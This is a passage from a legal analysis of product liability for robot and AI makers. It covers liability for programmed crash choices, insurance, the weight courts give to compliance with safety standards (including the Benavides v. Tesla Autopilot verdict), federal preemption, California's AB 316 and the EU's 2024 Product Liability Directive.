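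Wu also suggests preparing for the jury before anyone sues. Jury consultants can tell a manufacturer what conduct angers jurors and how to present its safety programme. Presentation may matter, since the median award in Viscusi's sequel was lower when the company explained what its analyses were for. A consultant could test such an explanation on mock jurors.

Wu also advises manufacturers to build up a group of defence experts who know the technology and can explain it to jurors. Vidmar cites mock-jury research in which awards fell when the defence proposed its own damages figure, at least when an expert presented it. Wu advises defence lawyers to share briefs and news of cases through bar groups.

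### Programmed crash choices

Designers sometimes weigh one person's life against another's. Wu's 2015 chapter mentions a self-driving car that cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If a programmer decided in advance which one the car should hit, that rider could sue over the decision.

In *Autonomous vehicles, trolley problems, and the law*, Wu (2020) examines a choice like the one in the trolley problem, a thought experiment in moral philosophy in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Wu imagines a manufacturer that believes it is right to save a large group, and designs its car to steer away from the group and towards a single individual. He concludes that the manufacturer could be liable to that individual.

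Suppose the car is heading for five people on a crossing, swerves as designed, and hits a man on the pavement. Nothing malfunctioned, so the man would argue that the design itself was defective. His expert could propose software that brakes hard but never steers towards a bystander. He could also argue that nobody standing on a pavement expects a car to steer at them. The company's best reply would probably be to argue, under the risk-utility test, that the design saves more people than it kills. Wu thinks product liability law in some jurisdictions may let a company make the ethical choice without liability, but he concludes that a risk remains.

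He then considers three traditional defences and finds that none of them protects the manufacturer effectively. The ordinary limits of each defence help to explain why:

- **Necessity** can justify harm done in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. It works best for damage to property, such as breaking down a fence to stop a fire. *Killing by autonomous vehicles and the legal doctrine of necessity* discusses a major obstacle, the legal ban on intentional killing outside self-defence. Heymann (2023), in *Trolley Problems, Private Necessity, and the Duty to Rescue*, points out that the one person in the trolley problem becomes an involuntary rescuer of the others, although the law does not normally require people to help in a rescue at all.
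- **Defence of self** allows reasonable force against a threat. The man on the pavement was not threatening anyone.
- **Sudden emergency** makes allowance for people who have to react without time to think. A human driver might have had one second. The manufacturer made its choice months or years earlier and had time to discuss it.

Wu concludes that, under the law in 2020, programming a car to maximise collision avoidance appears to carry the least legal risk. Such a car tries to avoid hitting anyone and has no rule for choosing a victim. Its maker could still lose a case if the car should have braked sooner, but the plaintiff would have no design document explaining why the software steered towards him.

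Wu thinks only special legislation or regulation would effectively protect a manufacturer that still wants to program ethical choices. A statute could specify in advance which choices are lawful, instead of leaving that decision to a jury after someone has been hurt.

An ethical design does not prove that a manufacturer took reasonable care. The manufacturer could consult philosophers, document every step and choose what it believes is right, and still have to pay the person its car hit.

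Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* calls it an illusion that deciding whom to kill is a paramount challenge for automated vehicles. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, look for legally grounded ways to handle conflicts between safety and the rules of the road. One such conflict arises when a car has to cross a solid line to give a cyclist enough room, which will happen far more often than a choice between victims.

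### Insurance

Even a careful manufacturer will lose or settle some cases, and Wu advises it to insure against them. In return for a premium, the insurer defends the company and pays settlements and judgments within the terms of the policy.

In both 2015 and 2019, Wu said insurers were only beginning to understand these products. Insurers normally use past losses to set premiums, but self-driving cars had no such history. He expected insurers to start with comparable products, such as conventional cars and mobile devices. Meanwhile, a manufacturer might need a policy written for its own risks. He predicted that more insurers would later enter the market with standard policies and that premiums would fall. He also thought insurers would probably cover privacy and security breaches.

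The 2014 drone paper dealt with the same shortage of data. Breyer and colleagues relied mainly on military drone accidents and on mishaps in civilian airspace. They discussed buying insurance from US companies and through Lloyd's of London, a market known for covering unusual risks.

Drone insurance has since developed much as Wu predicted. Liberty Mutual (2019) advertised that it had its own data and models for assessing drone risks and used customers' flight histories to help manage those risks. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), by February 2025 residents of all 50 states could insure drones under 55 pounds by the hour, month or year through Skywatch.AI's website or app.

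But these policies are for people and companies that fly drones. A manufacturer has a different risk, because one design defect can affect every unit it has sold. Past losses are also less useful for predicting future ones when software keeps changing. Swiss Re's *New risks from drone technology* (2025) warned that a software update could make airspace less secure "by the click of a button", and that a single aircraft accident can lead to claims of hundreds of millions of dollars.

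The progress with drones therefore does not mean that a robot or AI company can rely on a standard policy. It should check whether its policy covers harm that follows an update, and whether the limit is high enough for many accidents with the same cause. It should also ask about punitive damages, which Wu's advice on insurance does not address. Some states, including California, do not allow insurers to pay them, so the company would have to pay that part of a verdict itself.

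## How much compliance with standards helps in court

Wu advises companies to base their safety programmes on ISO and similar standards. He warns that following these standards may not protect a company in court, but he says little about how courts treat evidence of compliance. In most states, the jury can hear that a product met a standard and still find it defective. Compliance with a government regulation sometimes counts for more. In some Pennsylvania cases, the jury is not allowed to hear about compliance at all.

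### Custom, regulations and voluntary standards

The classic case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1932. Two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather reports. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners negligent, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting available equipment. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but the court decides how much care the law requires.

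Complying with a standard that robot makers wrote together is some evidence that a company acted reasonably, but a jury can still find the company negligent. The same is true of following common industry practice. If no robot maker fits a sensor that stops the arm when a hand comes near, that is some evidence that leaving it out was reasonable. But a jury can still find the company negligent if the sensor is cheap and has been on the market for years.

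Under section 4 of the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability, a product whose design or warning violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risk the rule was meant to reduce. For example, a car whose brakes violated a federal braking rule would be defective in a suit over a crash that happened because it could not stop in time, but not automatically in a suit over a fire. Compliance has a weaker effect, since the jury may consider it but it does not rule out a defect.

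Section 4 does not cover voluntary standards, so a plaintiff can use noncompliance with one only as evidence, as Barr did with Toyota's MISRA violations. A voluntary standard can gain legal force if a government agency writes it into a regulation.

### What 107 reported cases show

Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, examined how courts apply these rules. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", and for the names of standards bodies alongside design-defect terms. After reading the results, they identified 107 cases with relevant discussion of industry standards. They found that compliance is almost never conclusive and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself.

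This supports Wu's warning, but it does not show how much compliance improves a manufacturer's chances, because Hurwitz and Lu do not report how often companies that met a standard won. They used only reported decisions, which leave out most settlements and many jury verdicts, and they describe the sample as incomplete and too small for econometric analysis. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of their survey from their outlines and case summaries. Hurwitz revised it, but one footnote still cites a case under a name that combines those of two different cases. The main finding is probably sound, since it agrees with section 4 and with well-known decisions, but a lawyer should check the individual citations before using them.

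The survey is most useful for the questions it identifies, including what a standard is supposed to prove. Often a standard is a benchmark for whether the company was careless or the product defective. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal court in Georgia let jurors consider ISO standards as one factor but would not instruct them that a violation was conclusive. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), the California Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom for a narrower purpose. It could help show whether an alternative design was feasible and what it would cost, but Toyota could not use it simply to show that the company had been careful.

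A plaintiff can also use a standard to show that a company's advertising was untrue. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a court allowed expert opinions that the defendant had promoted its compliance with certain standards without testing for it. Toyota's public statements that it followed MISRA C were open to a similar attack. A company should not advertise compliance with a standard that its engineers follow only in part.

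Courts also consider whom a standard addresses. US workplace safety rules apply to employers, so in *Noskowiak v. Bobst* (2005) a court rejected an expert's use of them against a manufacturer. Other courts have admitted such rules where they dealt with a product's own safety features. In *Whyte v. Stanley Works*, the court did not let the defendant use a standard for hammers to argue that the user had misused one, because jurors might have thought that the standard bound the user. A robot maker could face a similar dispute over ISO 10218. If a worker is hurt because a fence was missing, the maker will argue that the installer was responsible for following the part on workplace installations.

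A standard's publication date also affects what it can prove. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), the Mississippi Supreme Court held that an IEEE standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what was widely known in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let the plaintiffs use a later standard to show that their proposed design had been feasible. Plaintiffs could therefore cite ISO 25785-1 against a company selling humanoid robots today, even though ISO had not finished the standard when the robot was sold. It would be weak evidence of what the company knew, but better evidence of what it could have built. Hurwitz and Lu expect plaintiffs to make the same argument about software updates, citing a safety patch as proof that the earlier version could have been safer.

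Courts sometimes consider who wrote a standard. In *Bhoodai*, the court thought ISO's development process made its standards more trustworthy. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin court pointed to doubts about whether the committee behind a voluntary standard represented a broad range of interests. Both cases give some support to Wu's concern about standards that an industry writes for itself, although he was writing about jurors rather than judges.

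Many of the disputes are about expert witnesses. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond* (2001), a court excluded an expert who had listed the relevant standards but never applied them to the machine. The defence experts Wu tells manufacturers to recruit therefore need to show, step by step, how the standard applies to the product and what it required.

### Where the jury may not hear about compliance

*Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023) is the hardest case for Wu's advice. Michael Sullivan was hurt when the platform of a Werner mobile scaffold gave way. Werner wanted to show the jury that the scaffold met government regulations and industry standards. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer in a strict liability case cannot use such evidence to show that its product's design is not defective under the risk-utility test.

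The court reasoned that strict liability is about the product, and that "compliance evidence does not prove any characteristic of the product" but draws attention to the manufacturer's conduct and to what a standards body would think. A plaintiff can take advantage of this by not claiming negligence. In an earlier Pennsylvania case, *Webb v. Volvo*, compliance with federal car safety standards became irrelevant once the negligence claim was gone.

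A company that relied on certificates for its defence would have little evidence to show a Pennsylvania jury. Wu's programme would still be worth having, mainly because its tests and design changes may prevent the accident. The test results may also be admissible where the certificate is not, because they describe the product. If the maker of the LIDAR mounting had shaken it at twice the force of highway driving and it held, an expert could probably report that result without mentioning the standard that required the test. The company's records should therefore state what the product withstood as well as which clause of the standard it satisfied.

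Compliance evidence is also useful if the plaintiff sues for negligence, where the central issue is the company's conduct. A manufacturer that sells one design nationwide will also be sued in other states, many of which admit the evidence. In every state, the evidence matters less when the claim is a manufacturing defect, because designing a product to a good standard does not excuse a mistake in making it, such as a badly welded bracket.

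### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The largest recent test of these rules arose from a crash on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S and had switched on Autopilot, which steered the car and controlled its speed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. When he dropped his phone and reached down for it, the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

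According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but did not warn McGee of them or apply the emergency brakes. McGee told police he had looked down, and he later settled with the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more features:

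- geofencing, which would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road
- a camera that checked whether the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

Tesla relied partly on SAE J3016, a standard that sorts driving automation into levels. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, which means the driver must watch the road at all times. The plaintiffs tried to keep the standard out of the trial, but Judge Beth Bloom let Tesla use it. The standard could give Tesla only limited help, because it is a set of definitions and does not require the car to check that the driver is watching.

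Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes two design claims that Bloom allowed to go to trial. Jurors could find that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it could not handle, and that the company did too little to keep them attentive. The owner's manual said Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in about three months of ownership. Each one disabled Autopilot, but he could restore it by putting the car in park and then back into drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, and Bloom left the question to the jury.

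In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so blaming McGee reduced Tesla's share without defeating the claim.

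Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or amend the judgment. Bloom refused in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, as case No. 26-10858. The appeal appears to still be pending.

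The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, makes the fullest argument from industry standards. It states that the 2019 Model S met or exceeded every industry standard that applied at the time, that the three missing features were neither customary nor expected by ordinary buyers, and that braking for objects outside the lane could have made the car stop for nonexistent hazards. Florida law also judges a design by the technical knowledge available when the product was made. The Chamber adds that Tesla might have faced less liability if it had left out driver assistance, and that this would discourage companies from offering it.

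The last point deserves weight, because the plaintiffs did not argue that every car needed these features. But the argument from custom has the same weakness as the tug owners' argument in 1932, which is that a feature can be rare and still be feasible. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with a driver-facing camera and a hands-free system that worked only on mapped highways. The Chamber also does not name the standards that the car met in its brief, so readers cannot tell whether any of them dealt with inattentive drivers or unsuitable roads.

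Compliance may help Tesla more against the punitive damages. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence for such damages, and the Chamber cites decisions in which the state's courts refused them against companies that had met industry standards. In the closest case, *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), which also involved Autopilot, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages because Autopilot was state of the art, complied with industry and regulatory standards, and came with repeated warnings. Federal courts normally follow such decisions when they apply Florida law.

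The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law firm and policy centre, argues in a second brief that compliance should rule out punitive damages. In one of the cases it cites, the court treated compliance only as evidence against punitive damages, which may not be decisive alone. The plaintiffs also had evidence about Tesla's conduct that compliance with technical standards would not rebut. A Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and Tesla had recorded McGee's misuse of Autopilot without significantly restricting him.

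The parties also disagree about the maximum punitive award. Florida caps most of these awards at three times compensation. The Chamber contends that compensation here means only Tesla's $42.57 million share, which would make the limit $127.71 million. Bloom used the full $129 million, which makes the limit about $387 million and leaves the award intact. Michigan Public (2025) reported a similar dispute over a pre-trial agreement, which Tesla reads as reducing its total bill from $243 million to $172 million.

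If the appeals court accepts only the argument about punitive damages, Tesla would still owe about $43 million but save $200 million. Avoiding punitive damages may be the most valuable use of compliance evidence for a manufacturer with a good safety record. Hurwitz and Lu found several other cases where courts treated compliance as a reason to refuse punitive damages, including one over a forklift that met both voluntary standards and workplace rules.

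### Preemption and statutory presumptions

A manufacturer gets its strongest protection from preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Because product liability is mostly state law, preemption can end a claim before a jury hears it.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiff argued that her 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint while the technology developed, and the US Supreme Court held that a state duty to install airbags would conflict with that policy. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked claims over a medical device that had passed the federal government's most demanding approval process, because Congress had expressly displaced state requirements. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), federal approval of a drug's label did not stop a patient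 from suing over its warnings.

Detailed federal regulation therefore does not preempt a state claim unless Congress has displaced the claim or the claim conflicts with federal law. The federal car safety statute also says that meeting a safety standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability, although Honda won despite that clause. ISO 26262 is not federal law, so it cannot preempt a state claim by itself. A robot or AI company would need a federal rule that covers the specific feature in dispute.

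Some states give regulatory compliance extra weight but do not treat it as a complete defense. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the federal safety standards for the risk in question. The plaintiff can rebut this presumption by showing that the standards were inadequate to protect the public, as the plaintiffs tried to do in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021). Michigan has a similar presumption for products generally.

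### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. For example, if a warehouse robot learns a shortcut through an area where people work and hits someone, its maker cannot escape liability by saying that the robot chose the route itself.

Under AB 316, the maker can still use other defences, such as disputing that the robot caused the injury, arguing that nobody could have foreseen it, or blaming a worker who had disabled a barrier. The law does not mention technical standards, so it does not change their weight in California courts. The risk analysis Wu recommends may matter more, because a company that cannot blame the machine has to explain what it did to anticipate the machine's behaviour.

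### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's Directive 2024/2853 covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. A claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court must presume the defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage suffered, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption. Section 4 of the American Restatement is stricter because it treats the breach itself as a defect.

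Courts must take safety requirements into account when they decide whether a product is defective, but a manufacturer that meets them all can still be liable. It has a complete defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. Breaking a purely voluntary standard does not trigger the presumption.

Standards can still help indirectly. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that follows officially recognised European standards is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. This presumption would make it harder for a claimant to show a breach of the Act, but it would not prove the system was safe.

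The directive also makes Wu's advice on records more important in Europe. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. A company that has deleted its design files could therefore have to prove that its product was safe. These files may also need to cover years of updates, because a manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by software changes under its control.
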